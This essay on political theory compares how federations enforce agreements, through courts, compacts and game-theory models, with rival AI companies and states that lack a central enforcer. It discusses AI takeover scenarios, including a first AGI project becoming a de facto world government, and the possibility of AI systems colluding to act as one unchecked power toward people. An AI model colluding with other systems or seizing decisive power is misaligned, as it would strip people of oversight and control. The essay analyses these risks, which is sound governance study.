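# Rival AI Powers Without a Shared Constitution or Central Enforcer

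## How federal members check each other, and what rival AI powers lack

A federation is a union whose member governments keep powers of their own under a common constitution and a central government, as in the United States, Switzerland and Australia. Its members compete for money, water and industry, and they quarrel often, but they seldom fight, because each can take its complaint to a body that all of them must obey. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hope that the companies and states competing to build the most capable AI systems, or the systems themselves, could restrain one another in much the same way, so that none dominates the rest. An obvious weakness in the comparison is that the states of the world have no common government above them.

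The word "federalism" once covered powers with no central enforcer. It comes from the Latin *foedus*, a covenant, and before the American Constitution it referred mostly to pacts between independent states for nonaggression and mutual protection (Aranson, 1990, *Federalism*). The Americans added a strong common government that the members set up to act for them and police them. They also fixed the members' own share of authority in constitutional law, so that the central government could not withdraw it at will, the way an American state can withdraw a city's powers. Aranson adds that a written constitution does not enforce itself. The Supreme Court had to work out the limits of national and state power over two centuries of lawsuits.

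### A river, a court and an unpaid debt

The Republican River rises in Colorado, cuts across a corner of Kansas, runs through Nebraska and then re-enters Kansas, so Nebraska's farmers can pump its water before it reaches Kansans downstream. In 1943 the three states ratified a compact, a formal agreement between states, that gave Nebraska roughly 49% of the basin's natural supply, Kansas 40% and Colorado 11%. Congress approved the compact, which made it federal law. The states' chief water officials run a joint administration that measures stream flow and calculates after the fact whether each state kept to its share. This is verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

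The arrangement worked for decades. Then Nebraskans drilled thousands of wells, and in 1998 Kansas complained to the Supreme Court that the pumping was draining the river. The Court agreed that groundwater counted, and in 2002 the states settled on a new way of measuring each state's use, averaged over five years, or two in dry periods. At the first check, for 2005 and 2006, Nebraska had exceeded its share by 70,869 acre-feet, about 17%. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the Court traced the breach to Nebraska's internal politics. The legislature took a year and a half to amend its water law. The plans that followed called for only a 5% cut in pumping and left control to local boards, made up mostly of irrigators, who would pay no part of any penalty. A government can sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to control the people whose conduct the agreement covers, and a state that signed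 for its AI companies would face the same problem.

Kansas went first to the joint administration and then to non-binding arbitration. Neither resolved the dispute, so Kansas sued. The Court appointed a special master, an official who hears the evidence and recommends a ruling, and in 2015 it adopted his recommendations. Nebraska had to pay Kansas $3.7 million for Kansas's loss and another $1.8 million from its own gains.

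Water is worth much more on Nebraska's farmland than on Kansas's. If Nebraska gains more from overuse than Kansas loses, and the only penalty is to repay Kansas's loss, Nebraska keeps the difference every time it cheats. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, called this "nearly a recipe for breach". The second sum, $1.8 million, did not remove the whole profit. The master thought that Nebraska's gain was probably several times Kansas's loss and described the extra award as a small portion of the difference, so Nebraska very likely came out ahead on those two years even after paying. The Court accepted this because Nebraska had since reformed, with pumping cuts five times as large and a power to shut off water use in dry years, and because the Court could take all of the gain next time, a threat that provided most of the deterrence.

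Nebraska also won a Court-ordered correction to the accounting formula, which had been charging it for water that its farmers brought in from another river, the Platte. Nebraska's Natural Resources Districts, in *Supreme Court Decision Benefits Nebraska Water Users, Taxpayers* (2015), valued the change at about $20 million a year, far more than the award to Kansas. These local water districts had reason to stress the good news, but the figure helps explain why a state that loses one claim may still want the court to exist. Nebraska's legislature created a fund to pay up to $5.5 million under any order in the case (Nebraska Statutes, *Republican River Compact Litigation Contingency Cash Fund*). The Kansas Water Office, in *Republican River Basin Projects*, records that $2 million of the award went to the Kansas attorney general's fund for interstate water litigation.

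Nebraska was willing to pay in the river case, so the case leaves open what happens when a state refuses, a question that an older dispute comes closer to answering. When West Virginia broke away from Virginia and became a state, it took on a fair share of Virginia's earlier public debt. Virginia sued over the debt in 1906 and won a judgment of about $12.4 million in 1915. West Virginia did not pay, arguing that it owned only property in public use, which no marshal could seize. Its legislature met in 1916 and adjourned without taking up the debt. Virginia then asked the Court to order the legislators to levy a tax.

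In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia v. West Virginia* (1918), Chief Justice Edward White held that the power to decide a dispute between states includes the power to enforce the decision, even against a state's own government. He wrote that every branch of the federal government supported that power, and that Congress, which maintains the armies, could legislate to make West Virginia keep its contract. The Court postponed choosing a remedy because it hoped never to have to coerce a state. In 1919 West Virginia's legislature voted to pay about $1.06 million in cash and $13.5 million in bonds, according to the state treasurer's report in Johnson (1920), *Payment of the Virginia Debt*. The state finished paying off the debt in 1939 with a property tax. The timing of the 1919 vote suggests that the threat worked, though it was probably not the only motive. Kenneth R. Bailey, in the *West Virginia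 Encyclopedia*, notes that state officials also wanted a better bond rating so that they could borrow for public works.

### Rules, judge and enforcer

These bargains lasted because they had rules, a judge and an enforcer. The compact and the debt contract set the rules, the Court was the judge, and the enforcer was the rest of the federal government, with its taxes and army, though it never had to act. These functions can exist separately, though Americans usually encounter them together. Under the Articles of Confederation, which bound the American states before the Constitution, Congress could decide a dispute between two states but could not make the loser comply. White blamed that gap for bringing the states to the edge of war and for some bloodshed.

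A bargain over AI could have the opposite gap, with a means of enforcement but no judge. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that would sit with AI chips and block uses that break an agreed rule. One option would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing power through a system of operating licences. A bloc that switched off its rival's chips would be acting on its own reading of the rules. Another option would prevent a state from using a newly trained model until it had shared the model with the others, but the paper acknowledges that this is hard to build without a trusted third party to hold the model in escrow.

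Scholars of international relations call the absence of any authority above the parties *anarchy*. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and mostly live in peace, but they lack a *guarantor*, someone who can make the parties to a bargain keep it, by force or by other penalties. For Kansas and Nebraska, the guarantor is the federal government, acting through the Court.

Without a guarantor, parties often run into a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain they all prefer fails because none can be sure the others will keep it later. If there were no Constitution, Kansas and Nebraska would still both gain from a fixed split of the Republican River, since the alternative is an expensive feud. But Kansas would know that Nebraska could take as much water as it liked once its wells were in the ground, and might reasonably prefer to fight before the drilling began. The Supreme Court made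 nearly this point in 2015, when it found it hard to imagine a downstream state trading away its right to sue if the upstream state could then ignore the deal. On this account, the states might never have signed the compact without a guarantor to enforce it.

A *self-enforcing agreement* lasts without an outside enforcer because each party keeps it out of its own interest, given what the others will do if it does not. Two states could share two rivers this way if each were upstream on one of them, because either could respond to the other taking too much water by holding back water on the river it controls. Kansas cannot respond this way on a single river where it is downstream. Whether rival AI powers could manage without a guarantor depends in large part on whether each can still withhold something from the others, or act against them, after a breach.

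### The hope that AI rivals will check each other

The Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, gives the fullest version of the comparison with constitutional government in its book *Gaming the Future*. The chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, starts from the fear of a "singleton", a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) that dominates the world. An AGI could do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. The chapter proposes instead a world of many AI systems with different goals, each too small to overpower the rest and constrained by what the others do jointly.

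The chapter's main precedent is the US Constitution. On this reading, its framers gave each official the least power needed for the job and set institutions against one another, rather than trying to build an institution with the right goals. They accepted slowness to avoid tyranny. The book also recommends studying the balance between central and member governments in Switzerland, Canada, Australia and the old Dutch United Provinces. It cites Eric Drexler, who proposed in the 1980s that AI systems could control other AI systems, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman thinks a great many AIs stopping the occasional bad actor is far more likely than one AI becoming a billion times more powerful than anything else.

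A military argument supports the same conclusion. If a state believes that a rival will soon be able to take over the world with AI, it has a reason to strike first, even if the belief is false. The leader cannot convincingly promise not to use its lead once it has it, which is the sort of commitment problem Kansas would face, with nuclear weapons added. If nobody were close to such a lead, this reason to strike would disappear. The post *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, also from the Foresight Institute, makes this argument and others against concentration, including the dangers that one organisation would permanently lock in its own values and that ruthless people would fight their way to the top of it.

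*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) draws on separation of powers and federalism to propose independent oversight bodies with subpoena power, and grants of authority to AI systems that expire unless renewed. Both proposals make sense inside a country. A subpoena works because a court will punish whoever ignores it, and the expiry of an AI system's authority has an effect only if someone can switch the system off.

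The main objection to the comparison is that constitutional checks depend on this kind of backing. A state legislature that resists Congress, or a president who resists the courts, acts within a system that decides who wins and enforces the decision. The blogger Bayesian Investor raised this objection to *Gaming the Future* in July 2022. The book's outlook is hopeful as long as all dealings are voluntary, but it is not obvious what would make everyone follow that rule, or even what counts as voluntary. The blogger also worries about collusion. The Constitution works partly because politicians are bad at conspiring with one another. AI systems might be very good at it, and could then check each other properly while still acting as one unchecked government toward people.

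On enforcement, supporters reply that software, unlike a politician, can be open to inspection. If two AI agents can read each other's code, each may be able to verify in advance how the other will respond, and cooperate where two people would not dare to. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* extends the idea to agreements between states, without any central broker. This could make some bargains self-enforcing, but it is weakest where the stakes are highest. Bayesian Investor doubts that an AI could be sure which code its counterpart was really running, and a government that had shown its rivals a well-behaved agent could replace it the next day. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) adds that in a world of several AGIs, people would have to distrust one another's use of AI as well as the AIs. It suggests international agreements, verification and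 perhaps off-switches under joint monitoring, but someone would still have to enforce these.

### Firms, states, and a firm that outgrows its state

How much the objection matters depends on who the rivals are. Two AI companies in one country are better placed than Kansas and Nebraska. Their government already serves as a guarantor, they never had armies to give up, and a court can seize their property without the caution that White showed toward West Virginia. The government may choose not to act, but that is a failure of will or law. An American company and a Chinese one have no common guarantor, so a bargain between them is only as reliable as the relations between their governments.

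States are the clearest example of anarchy, meaning that no higher authority governs them. They are also unevenly matched, which makes it harder for them to check each other. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, countries behind the United States and China hope for a multipolar AI world, but they may never catch up if AI development keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly.

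The remaining possibility is a company that starts under a government's law and becomes too powerful for that government to punish. The laws and courts would still exist, but the company would hold an *irreversible lead*, an advantage so large that the others can no longer punish whoever holds it. It would be in the position Nebraska would occupy if there were no Supreme Court to settle disputes over the river. *Welcome New Players* concedes that the voluntary order could break down if one entity grew until the rest of the world was not much bigger.

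| Arrangement | Rules | Judge | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas and Nebraska | Compact, also federal law | Supreme Court | Federal government |
| American states under the Articles of Confederation | The Articles | Tribunal under Congress | None |
| AI firms in one country | Statutes and contracts | National courts | National government |
| Rival states with an AI treaty | The treaty | Only if they agree on one | Only the parties themselves |
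| Rival states able to disable each other's chips | Whatever they agree | None | Each bloc against the others |
| A firm that has outgrown its state | Statutes it can ignore | Courts it can ignore | None strong enough |

Rivals who lack a guarantor could try to create one, but they would face the *guarantor dilemma*: a guarantor that is too weak cannot hold the parties to their bargain, and one strong enough to do so may be able to dominate them. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists dangers on both sides. The dangers of having no strong centre include repeated takeover attempts, dangerous technology in many hands, and traps in which everyone's self-interest leaves everyone worse off. The dangers of having one include corruption, permanent rule by one set of values, and a single point of failure. James Madison raised a similar worry in 1788 when, defending the Constitution, he wrote that a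 government must first be able to control the governed and must then be made to control itself.

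## Arguments about whether a strong enforcer can itself be restrained

The guarantor dilemma is older than the American Constitution. Philosophers first argued about it as a problem among individuals, who need someone to stop them from robbing and killing one another but may then need protection from that person. Later writers applied the same arguments to governments, and a few now apply them to whoever controls the most capable AI.

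### Hobbes's sword and Locke's lion

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for an enforcer without limits in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war in England. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote, because people break promises that are hard to keep when they have no punishment to fear. He rejected weaker arrangements. A small alliance gives no security, since a few extra men on the other side can decide the fight. A large crowd gives none either if each person follows their own judgement, because its members get in one another's way. Uniting only for the length of a war is not enough, because allies fall out once the common enemy has gone. Hobbes concluded that people must permanently hand all their power to one man or one assembly.

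Hobbes thought it made no sense to hold the sovereign to rules. Setting laws above the sovereign, he argued in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, also sets up a judge above him with the power to punish him. That judge would then be the real sovereign. If laws bound the judge too, a third power would have to punish the second, and so on without end. Hobbes also didn't think people could make the sovereign safe by splitting up his functions. If one body raises money, another commands the army and a third makes the laws, he argued, the country has three factions and no government. He also held that subjects who had set up a monarch could not lawfully remove him without his permission.

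John Locke, in *Second Treatise* (1689), replied that people who accepted such a bargain would be guarding themselves against polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be eaten by lions. He argued that a person at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than a person at the mercy of 100,000 separate men, because nothing ensures that the commander's will is better than theirs, and his force is 100,000 times greater. Locke also denied that an absolute ruler ends the lawless condition that Hobbes feared. If the ruler wrongs a subject, there is still no judge between them, and the subject has given up the right to fight back.

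Locke wanted to keep the enforcer but limit its power. He proposed an assembly that would rule by settled, published laws instead of sudden decrees, and whose members would afterwards live under those laws themselves. The assembly would hold its power in trust, and the people would keep a supreme power to remove it if it betrayed that trust. This stops Hobbes's endless series of judges, because the last judge is the people as a whole. Hobbes had already objected that if private citizens may decide when to obey, each will decide in their own favour and the state will fall apart. Locke thought this fear exaggerated, since people put up with a great deal before they revolt.

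*America's Relation to World Order* (2018) presents the United States as a working example of what Hobbes thought impossible, a sovereign that cannot set the extent of its own powers. The Constitution limits those powers, and courts and lawyers interpret the limits. This is legally accurate, but a follower of Hobbes would ask why a president who commands an army obeys a court that has no force of its own. Locke's answer is that the people can remove a government that breaks its trust, but they can do this only if they are still strong enough.

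Hobbes thought anarchy among states caused less misery than anarchy among individuals. Kings, he wrote, face each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries, but their subjects can still farm and trade. His case for a sovereign also rested on people being roughly equal, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. States have never been that equal, but even the strongest has usually had to fear a coalition. A state with an irreversible lead in AI would have nothing to fear even from all the others combined, so they would be living under a sovereign they had never agreed to set up.

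### Kant's league, and a republic at its centre

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant accepted that reason requires states, like individuals, to give up their lawless freedom and live under common, enforceable laws, which would ultimately produce a world republic. Because states do not want one, he proposed a substitute, a federation of free states that would grow to include them all. It would aim to end all wars, where a peace treaty ends only one, but it would have no power to coerce its members. Kant also preferred a federation because he expected laws to lose their force as a government spread over more territory, so that a power that absorbed all the others would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

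Hobbes would object that no one can force the members of this league to keep their agreement. Kant relied on the members' own constitutions to keep the peace. He expected republics to hesitate before starting a war because the citizens who would have to fight and pay for it have a say in the decision. Established democracies have very rarely fought each other, which gives him some support. That record is less reassuring about the United States and China, which have different forms of government. Citizens may also hesitate less when machines do the fighting.

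The atomic bomb briefly made a world state seem practical. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) dates the end of serious interest to the 1946 failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic weapons. No state would trust its safety to a world government while other states had the bomb or could soon build one. A strong central authority for AI would meet the same distrust if its members kept their own advanced systems. If they all gave those systems up, they would depend entirely on the authority's good behaviour.

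Kant also hoped that a powerful and enlightened republic might become the core around which the league formed. The United States after 1945 is the nearest example. Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) describes how it organised alliances, institutions and open markets, provided security to its partners, and kept special privileges for itself. His earlier book, *After Victory*, argued that a dominant state can make its power acceptable by binding itself to institutions. The strong version of the claim was that the United States had bound itself to them so thoroughly that it could not get out. George W. Bush's administration then tried to get out, which Ikenberry calls a puzzle for his theory. His weaker version was that a president who tried would be penalised. He thinks the administration may well have been, and notes that it retreated from its policies in its last years. A penalty that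 takes years to arrive may be enough to discipline an ordinary great power, but it would do little against one whose lead was growing too fast for the others to recover.

### Madison's arithmetic

The defenders of the American Constitution thought that a strong centre could be safe if its members kept the means to resist it. In *The Federalist 51*, James Madison described a double protection. The people divide power between the state and federal governments, and then divide each government's share among separate branches, so that the governments control each other and each also controls itself. In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison addressed what the states could do if the federal government ignored this division, in part by comparing the size of a federal army with that of the state militias.

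He expected the quarrel to end long before anyone fought. The federal government would need local help, and people could refuse to work with its officers while governors protested and legislatures obstructed its work. If several neighbouring states did this together, the federal government would be reluctant to confront them. If it tried to seize power anyway, every state would join the resistance, as the colonies had done against Britain.

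Madison then supposed the worst, a full-sized regular army entirely loyal to the federal government. By the best estimates of his time, no country could keep more than one in a hundred of its people under arms, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 men. A militia of nearly half a million citizens, with officers chosen from among themselves, would oppose them. Even the larger army would be outnumbered by more than sixteen to one, and Madison doubted that it could ever win.

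Besides numbers, Madison's argument relied on Americans having both weapons and local governments. European governments were afraid to let their people have weapons, and he thought that weapons alone might be enough for Europeans to overthrow their kings. If they also had local governments to gather the will of the people and direct their force, he was sure they would succeed. He assumed, too, that the danger would develop slowly and visibly. Traitors would have to win election after election and steadily enlarge the army, while the states watched and kept paying for it.

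A gun-rights advocate, in a commentary titled *Federalist No. 46*, thinks Madison was right for about a century and a half that Americans would not consent to a lasting military build-up. The commentary also describes a non-military kind of leverage. When Southern states resisted school desegregation, presidents sent troops a few times, but formal resistance ended only when the Civil Rights Act of 1964 cut off federal education money to segregated schools. A central authority that supplies something its members cannot do without may never need to use its army against them. An international body that controlled the supply of AI chips would have this kind of leverage.

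Madison's limit of one soldier per hundred people is based on armies of human soldiers, who need food and pay, leave farms and workshops short of labour, and come from the population they might have to suppress. If an army consisted largely of machines under AI control, its size would depend on factories, chips and electricity. Knowing that half a million citizens had rifles would then be little help in predicting who would win. The army would also contain few people who might refuse to fire on their neighbours.

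*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect such a change to matter. It builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe liberty as a narrow corridor between a state too weak to keep order and a state strong enough to crush society. The paper argues that free institutions depend for their enforcement on a balance between state and society, which technology can upset. It cites work by Van Noort suggesting that large-scale manufacturing made mass protest more likely and harder to put down, which strengthened ordinary people against the elites. AGI could work in the opposite direction by making it easy for a government to watch everyone.

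In 2022, Tesla recalled driving software that had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through empty junctions instead of stopping. Rolling stops are illegal, but police rarely punish them. Once software did the driving, regulators could see every rolling stop, and they insisted on full compliance. A government that could monitor people as closely might enforce every rule all the time, including rules that people tolerate only because officials usually ignore them.

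Bullock and colleagues write about officials more than soldiers, which bears on Madison's first line of defence, people refusing to cooperate with the centre. Human officials have their own loyalties and motives, and it is unclear whether AI systems in their place would have anything similar. A centre that ran its programmes through AI would not need the cooperation of reluctant local officials. If the AI were controllable and nobody had deliberately spread out the right to direct it, Bullock and colleagues expect that a very small group would make the decisions.

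The same paper also describes the opposite danger, that the state could become too weak to govern if AGI spreads faster among citizens and private groups than among governments. In Madison's terms, the militia would have gained on the army. His arithmetic could therefore still hold without human soldiers, provided that the members together held more AI power than the centre. It would be harder to rely on, though, because a project might gain a large lead in AI quickly and partly in secret, whereas Madison's states could see an army growing over many years. The paper argues from history and theory and does not estimate how quickly the balance could shift.

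### Deudney's union between anarchy and hierarchy

Theorists of international relations often distinguish hierarchy within states, where one authority holds a monopoly on legitimate force, from anarchy between states. On this view, rival AI powers must either go without a guarantor or accept a master.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), describes a third arrangement, "negarchy", in which the parts of a union have enough power to block, as distinct from power to act, to stop one another from taking over. His example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. It was not a full state, because the federal government had no monopoly of legitimate violence, and its members had too little autonomy for it to be a system of independent states. Deudney draws on an older republican tradition, including Locke's warning about a ruler who commands 100,000 men, that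 treats both despotism at home and attack from abroad as threats to security, so that protection from only one is not enough. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* likewise places both the union formed in 1789 and the system that followed 1947 in a "twilight" between domestic government and international relations.

The American arrangement counts against Hobbes's view that divided powers destroy each other, because it lasted for more than seventy years. The Civil War then ended it, and a follower of Hobbes could fairly say that his prediction came true late. Before the war, the South Carolina politician John Calhoun held that the people of each state had kept their sovereignty, while Daniel Webster and other nationalists held that it belonged to a national majority. No judge was acceptable to both sides on that question. The historian James McPherson observes that Americans commonly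 treated "United States" as a plural noun before 1861 and that it became singular after the war.

Deudney attributes the system partly to conditions particular to its time and place, though he thinks it may hold lessons for the European Union and for controlling nuclear weapons. The states had fought a revolution together, and no member had a weapon that could quickly overwhelm the rest. Rival AI powers have no such shared history, and one of them may develop such a weapon. Still, the case shows that a strong centre and well-armed members can coexist for decades without either absorbing the other.

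### A constitution has no outside enforcer either

Contrasting Kansas and Nebraska with rival AI powers assumes that a federation has a guarantor and the world does not. The political theorist Russell Hardin challenged the first half of that assumption in "Why a Constitution?" (1989). Courts enforce ordinary contracts, but no further court enforces the constitution that set up the courts. Hardin concluded that a constitution is something like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, not a contract. Once most people follow it, each person does best to follow it too, and replacing it would require many people to switch together.

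The political scientist Barry Weingast explained how such a rule could restrain a government in "The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law" (1997). In his game-theoretic model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens, and neither can remove him alone. The ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other, which then has a reason to stay quiet. The victims give in because they know that resisting alone will fail. Each group is safe only if both will resist an abuse of either. To do that, they need to agree beforehand on what counts as an abuse, and a written constitution can provide the agreement.

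Weingast's main example is seventeenth-century England. Charles II and then James II moved against the Whigs while the rival Tories supported them. When James turned on the Tories too, the two parties united to replace him in 1688, and they set out in writing what a king could not do. Later kings kept within those limits because they could expect both parties to oppose a violation, even one that hurt only one party.

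The objection applies to the river case too. Kansas could rely on the Supreme Court, and the Court relied on Congress and the president, but no one above Congress and the president forces them to back the Court. When Chief Justice White wrote in 1918 that every branch of government supported the Court's power over the states, he was describing a shared expectation. If Hardin and Weingast are right, the guarantor itself depends on a self-enforcing agreement. In that case, rival AI powers lack an agreement that other groups of people have managed to reach.

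Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, models the central government of a union as one more player rather than an "angelic constraint" on quarrelling regions. It can gain by taking powers that belong to the regions or by neglecting its own duties. The centre and the regions keep the rules only if each values its share of the union's future more than the gain from cheating now. Full compliance can last when all of them can see what the others do, but the temptation to cheat returns when they cannot tell a broken promise from bad luck, which is a reason to care about verification even inside a federation.

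Madison wrote in 1788 that the state and federal governments had a "common superior" in the people, though critics of the Constitution imagined them as enemies without one. A president who wanted to crush Kansas would need the cooperation of judges, soldiers and members of Congress from all over the country, some of them Kansans. The American and Chinese governments, by contrast, are much closer to the enemies those critics imagined. They answer to different people, and each would probably have the support of most of its own citizens in a dispute with the other.

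Coordination against a violator also requires parties other than the victim. A federal government that attacks one American state has to worry about how the other forty-nine will respond. If only two powers lead in AI and one breaks their agreement, the victim would have to punish it alone, perhaps after being weakened by the breach. Smaller countries could help if they controlled something the violator needed, such as parts of the chip supply chain, and were willing to accept the losses that helping would bring.

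Rivals also need time to respond to a violation. English politicians had several years to see what James was doing and organise against him. If one AI power gained an irreversible lead, the others could no longer do anything about a violation by the time they agreed it had happened. The difference between a federation and a group of rival AI powers is therefore one of degree, and states can reduce it somewhat by bringing in more parties, defining violations clearly or making breaches visible sooner. It is still a large difference, and it is greatest for two hostile states racing toward a decisive advantage and smallest for AI firms in one country.

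### Enforcers that can cooperate can collude

Economists have argued about the same problem in private policing. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), David Friedman imagined a society without a government, where people buy protection from competing firms. If customers of different firms had a dispute, the firms would rather pay an arbitrator than fight, because fighting is expensive, and law would then develop without a state.

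Tyler Cowen objected in "Law as a Public Good" (1992) that the firms would need some way to make one another obey the arbitrators. If they could jointly punish a firm that defied a ruling, for example by refusing to deal with it, they could use the same punishment on a firm that undercut their prices or on a newcomer. They would soon become a cartel with a monopoly of force, and therefore a government that no one had chosen. If they could not punish jointly, nothing would keep the peace. Cowen's firms face the guarantor dilemma even though none of them is dominant at the start.

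Friedman replied in "Law as a Private Good" (1994) that the firms need no joint organisation. Each pair can sign its own contract naming an arbitrator, and each firm keeps its word because it wants to go on dealing with the other. These contracts give no firm the means to punish a third for charging low prices. To keep out a newcomer, a cartel's members would have to refuse arbitration with it, but each would then risk costly fights with the newcomer's customers and be tempted to sign a contract with it instead. Cowen answered that the contracts are not really independent. Customers want protection against everyone they might quarrel with, so a newcomer needs agreements with most of the established firms, which gives those firms power over it.

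Friedman acknowledged in his book that the number of firms matters. He thought two or three agencies covering the whole United States might well conspire but ten thousand could not, and he guessed the real number would be closer to ten thousand. The number of firms and states that can build the most capable AI is much closer to three. The cost of computing power and energy keeps newcomers out even without a conspiracy. Friedman's contracts between pairs of firms also depend on the expectation of future dealings, which disappears if one side expects soon to be able to do without the other.

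Cowen's point is a problem for the hope that many AI systems or companies will act together to stop an occasional bad actor, since a group that can do so can also act against a harmless competitor or the public. The blogger Bayesian Investor's worry about collusion among AI systems is a special case of this danger. Limiting what the group can do together can reduce the danger, for example by letting it detect violations while leaving punishment to separate parties. But that also makes punishment less certain, which was Cowen's other point.

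### The first AGI project as a world government

A guarantor could also appear without anyone agreeing to create one. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, whatever its founders intended. The note is from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

They assume that alignment works, meaning that developers can make an AI system pursue the goals they choose. Somebody in the project must then choose those goals. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including when the written rules are unclear or need changing. If an intelligence explosion follows, in which AI improves very quickly because AI systems do the research, the project would soon have superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. That would give it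 an enormous advantage over the rest of the world.

The project might, for example, use that advantage to automate 99% or more of the economy, raise an army very quickly or disarm other powers without bloodshed. It might also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop others from building superintelligence. These examples are speculative. The project could still give its power away, for instance by publishing its models, but that would be its own decision.

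Each step could fail. If alignment does not work, people may lose control of the AI, and the project's board would then have no power to govern. If progress runs into bottlenecks or competitors catch up quickly, existing governments will probably remain in charge, a possibility the note also lists. The scenario requires a fast, long-lasting explosion, with most of the gains staying inside one project. The note argues that present evidence cannot rule this out, not that it will happen. It is labelled work in progress, and its recommendations are tentative.

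They think a private company is the least likely to become a world government because its government starts with far more force. That government can watch the company and take it over when the danger becomes clear. This is Madison's argument with the state in place of the militia, and both arguments depend on someone noticing the danger in time. A government-run project has no stronger authority above it at home. Other countries might still restrain it by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until it shared its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

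An international project would be harder to restrain from outside than a national one, because a group of allied governments would have more force, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the entire chip supply chain. The paper still argues for an international project, on the grounds that its members would restrain each other from within. If one government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The paper favours a coalition of democracies over a body of all countries, partly on the grounds that the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. Such answers roughly indicate public attitudes, but they are a poor guide to how governments would behave on a board.

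Forethought's proposed voting rules are meant to stop a member from taking over by legal means. Each country's share of the vote would be fixed, because after AGI a country might use digital citizens or artificial wombs to multiply its population very fast and outvote the rest. Votes would also be weighted, because with one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. The arrangement would be temporary, with a date for renegotiation, as Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, once had.

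These rules restrain the project only while the people and machines that run it obey the board. If one member hosted the data centres and its own citizens ran them, the other members' votes would count only while that member chose to honour them. Hobbes saw the same weakness in agreements that no one can enforce. The members could reduce the problem by spreading the hardware across several countries or by giving each member the means to shut the system down. Madison saw the state militias as a similar check on the federal government.

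Countries left outside the project would have no votes. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the prospect of a world government could drive these countries to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or launch military strikes. They therefore recommend giving outsiders large benefits and credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty later. They do not explain what would make those reassurances credible once the project was strong enough to break them.

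## A game-theory model of a centre and its members

A strong guarantor's promise is credible if the guarantor would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can express that comparison in formulas. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) does this for a union of states with no outside enforcer, where the centre and the members keep the rules only if they benefit from doing so. Such a union has its own guarantor dilemma, since under a weak centre the members leave the work to each other. The version published in 2005 has the same core, a trade-off among the benefits a centre provides, the penalties it can impose and what members lose by leaving.

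### Cooperation without a centre

The model begins with n members and no centre. Each year, every member contributes either 1 or nothing to a common project, such as shared defence. The project multiplies the total by a factor θ (theta), which is larger than 1 but smaller than n, and all members share the result equally, whether or not they contributed.

Suppose there are two members and θ is 1.5. If both contribute, the pool of 2 grows to 3 and each takes out 1.5, a gain of 0.5. If only one contributes, each takes out 0.75, so the contributor loses 0.25 and the other gains 0.75. A member does better that year by shirking, whatever the other does.

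Repetition can change this. The number δ (delta), between 0 and 1, measures how much a member values next year compared with this year. At δ = 0.9, a gain of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now, and a gain of 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. Suppose that everyone contributes until somebody shirks, and that nobody ever contributes again afterwards. A member that keeps contributing gains θ − 1 every year, worth (θ − 1)/(1 − δ) in total. A member that shirks gets θ(n − 1)/n once and nothing later. Contributing is at least as good when

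δ ≥ (n − θ)/(θ(n − 1)).

With θ at 1.5, two members need a δ of at least 0.33, three need 0.5 and six need 0.6. Solving the same formula for n gives the largest group that can cooperate, θ(1 − δ)/(1 − δθ), which is 6 when δ is 0.6. At that δ, contributing forever and shirking once are both worth 1.25 in a group of six. A seventh member raises the value of shirking to about 1.29, so cooperation fails. Shirking pays better in a large group because the shirker's missing contribution hardly reduces its own share.

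The project could be a set of safety precautions that every AI developer pays for and everyone benefits from. For developers in a race, δ depends on both their patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If they think there is an even chance that somebody will have won by next year, δ is at most 0.5. Two or three developers could still cooperate at 0.5, but four could not, so the small number of leading AI powers is an advantage. This calculation assumes that everyone can see who has shirked, and cooperation is harder to sustain when they cannot.

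### A centre that can punish and can also steal

De Figueiredo and Weingast then add a centre. Each member pays it a contribution of 1, and the centre spends x of this on the member, who values that spending at θx, and keeps the remaining 1 − x. The centre exposes each shirker with probability q and can make exposed shirkers pay a fine f, so members contribute if the expected fine, qf, is at least 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the fine must be at least 2, and if they catch a tenth, at least 10. In the Republican River case, the inspectors caught Nebraska, but the penalty was probably smaller than what the state gained by cheating.

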